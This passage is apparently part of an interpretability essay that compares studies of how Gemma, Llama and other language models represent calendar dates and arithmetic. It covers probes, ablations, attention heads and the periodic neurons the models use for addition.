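The researchers partly answer this objection with LEACE, a method designed to erase all linearly readable information about a concept. Removing the four directions it identified did not reduce accuracy either. But the model might still recover the date from elsewhere. According to the implementation notes, the ablation was applied at "the pre-token position", apparently the last token before the answer. If so, the month and day remain intact at their own tokens, where later layers can read them. Even an ablation at every token would leave nonlinear copies.

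The angle does not reliably predict what an ablation does, so it is not enough to resolve the question. The table compares several subspaces that the researchers removed from Gemma at layer 1.

| Subspace removed | Average angle to the damaging subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sine-cosine probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| LEACE | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| First four principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
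| Four directions from the model's gradients | 85.3° | 6 |
| Damaging subspace itself | 0° | 42 |

The principal components and the LEACE directions are at almost the same angle, but removing the first lowers the score by 18.5 points, while removing the second doesn't lower it. The paper's mathematical link between angle and damage assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. But in Gemma, the average activations for the 365 dates vary mostly along about 12 of 2,304 directions. A small overlap with one of those 12 can matter more than a larger overlap with a direction along which the activations barely vary.

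The damaging subspace is also a doubtful guide to how Gemma counts days, because its training rewarded any kind of failure. If the four directions contained only the dates, removing them should make the model give wrong numbers, but in at least one test it stopped giving numbers at all. Removing them raised the model's loss on the right answer by about 69, which divides that answer's probability by roughly 10³⁰. Guessing evenly among 365 durations, with no information about either date, would give a loss of only 5.9. The features most closely aligned with the subspace at layer 1 respond to the word "is", which comes just before the answer, so the ablation may have disrupted how the model starts an answer.

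The same ablation, however, had no effect on the model's accuracy at simple addition or counting and lowered it by 10 points on questions about removing items from a set, so it did not disable the model in general. Its effect also transferred only partly to other questions about dates. On those phrased as explicit comparisons, the ablation reduced accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%, about half its original level.

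It is also unclear whether there is only one such subspace. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the researchers trained subspaces of different sizes, including one with 4 dimensions and one with 12. If the model depended on one particular set of four directions, the 12-dimensional subspace should have contained it, but the cosines between the two subspaces averaged 0.45 and none was above 0.95. Removing the 12-dimensional subspace also did less damage than removing the 4-dimensional one, 35 points compared with 44.

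Another part of the paper suggests that Gemma does use calendar positions. The researchers looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that respond most strongly to pairs of dates a fixed distance apart. For many of the heads they found, that distance was about 30 or 61 days (one or two months). Removing the ten strongest heads together lowered performance by 17.2 points, although removing any one of them had no effect. To respond to the distance between two dates, a head must use some information about where each date falls in the year, though it may not get that information from the probe's directions.

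### Llama turns August plus six into fourteen

Feucht and colleagues make a stronger case for Llama-3.1-8B, because they tried to produce particular wrong answers instead of just any failure. They argue that, to find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, instead of moving halfway round its circle of months.

They first used the swapping form of DAS to find where the calculation happens. At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months to add made the model give the matching answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that part, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. The same change occurred at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

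This shows where the calculation happens but reveals little about its geometry. The subspaces for months and weekdays had up to eight dimensions, and six are enough to represent seven weekdays even if their positions are unrelated. The researchers moved activations between tasks to test whether they encoded a number.

In one direction, they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" at layer 18 into a question about months. If the model represents its intermediate answer as a number, it should then answer February whatever the original question was. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. It worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of calendar question.

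In the other direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The intervention succeeded in over 60% of cases if both kinds of answer count, and it never made the model name a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different answers even though both correspond to September, whereas a calculation on a 12-month circle would already have given them the same value.

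The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds numbers rather than moving round a circle. It often gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but copying its intermediate result into an addition problem frequently produced the correct sum, 30 (20 + 10). Across the month questions it got wrong, this happened in 63% of interventions. The model named the right month every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it was above 12. If it were moving round a circle, counting three months ahead should be as easy from November as from March.

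### Twenty-eight neurons and six periods

Llama's number 14 is itself stored on circles, but they follow the decimal system instead of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained sine-cosine probes on the answers to ordinary addition problems, using every period from 1 to 150. The periods that they could read reliably were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, explains the method with 6 + 8. The model works out the remainders separately:

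- modulo 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- modulo 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- modulo 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

These remainders are compatible with 4, 14, 24 and so on, so the model needs longer periods to choose among them. On the period-20 circle, 14 is ten steps, or half a turn, from both 4 and 24. However, all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. That would explain why the model sometimes answered 114.

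Addition at layer 18 depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward part. The researchers selected them because their outputs point strongly into the subspace for the answer to an addition problem. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%.

Each neuron belongs to one of the six periods. One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, which are ten hours apart. The neurons behave similarly whether the question is about months, weekdays or hours. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one.

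To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers changed them during calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so moving the activation to the position for 6 on each circle should change the answer from July to June. Such changes generally worked, even though the probes were trained only on ordinary addition. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves its account incomplete, though compelling. The researchers did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

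### What a period-12 probe would miss

A researcher who assumed that Llama adds months on a yearly circle might fit a period-12 probe at layer 18. The probe would have the same target for the sums 2 and 14, since both mean February. Even a perfect score would not show that the model still represents the two sums differently. Detecting this difference would require comparing questions with the same answer but different sums, such as "one month after January" (1 + 1) and "six months after August" (8 + 6).

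The probe could also appear to detect a yearly circle that the activation does not contain. If the activation contained only a perfect circle of period 10, and every sum in the data were equally common, the R² of a period-12 probe would depend on the range of sums.

| Sums in the data | R² of a period-12 probe on a period-10 circle |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 24 | 0.59 |
| 1 to 60 | 0.00 |

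Over a single year, waves with periods of 10 and 12 are similar enough that one can substitute for the other. They become distinguishable only when the data include many sums above 12. A linear probe that also uses Llama's other periods could match the period-12 wave even more closely. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same sums would not reveal the substitution, but testing it on sums outside the training range would.

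Feucht and colleagues' probes for the calendar circles were less likely to make this mistake, because they used only five principal components and the questions included additions of up to two full cycles. The researchers found no reliable circle for the answer until well after layer 18.

### Why the weekday interventions worked

The three sets of experiments intervened at different points and asked different things of the model.

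| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues | Fadnavis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Add days or months | Add days, months or hours | Count days between dates |
| Main models | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Token | Starting day or month | Last token | Apparently the last token |
| Layer | Strongest effects in early layers | 18 | 1 |
| Intervention | Write in a new value | Swap in another result | Delete directions |

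The first two results are compatible. A model can read "August" from a circle at its own token, turn it into 8, and add 6 by a method that doesn't use the circle. Writing a different month onto the circle at the start would then change the answer, as Engels and colleagues found. Their experiment shows that the circle can supply the starting value, but not that the model computes by moving around it. Llama 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B are similar, so this explanation is more plausible than a difference between models. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

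The conflict with the date experiment is harder to resolve. Counting the days between two dates is a different task, and Gemma is a smaller model that gets most of the questions wrong. But the difference in method could explain much of the disagreement. Engels and colleagues overwrote the circle and the rest of the activation, whereas Fadnavis and colleagues deleted only two directions. If a model stores the date in more than one way, the first test can succeed on it while the second has no effect.

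The probes also differed in their input. The weekday probe received only five principal components, so it could read only directions in which the activations vary a great deal. The date probe could use all 2,304 dimensions, and the directions it found contained less of the activation than random ones. In Gemma, removing the first four principal components did reduce accuracy, by 18.5 points, so a date probe restricted to such components might have found directions that affect accuracy.

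A fairer comparison would use the same intervention on both tasks. In Gemma, researchers could replace 15 March with 15 April at the date's own tokens, using the probe's circle and an average activation, and check whether the answer falls from 99 days to 68. They could also train a subspace on date swaps, requiring each swap to produce the correct new number and not just prevent the old one. After the ablation, they could fit a new probe at the date tokens and the last token to see whether the date is still readable.
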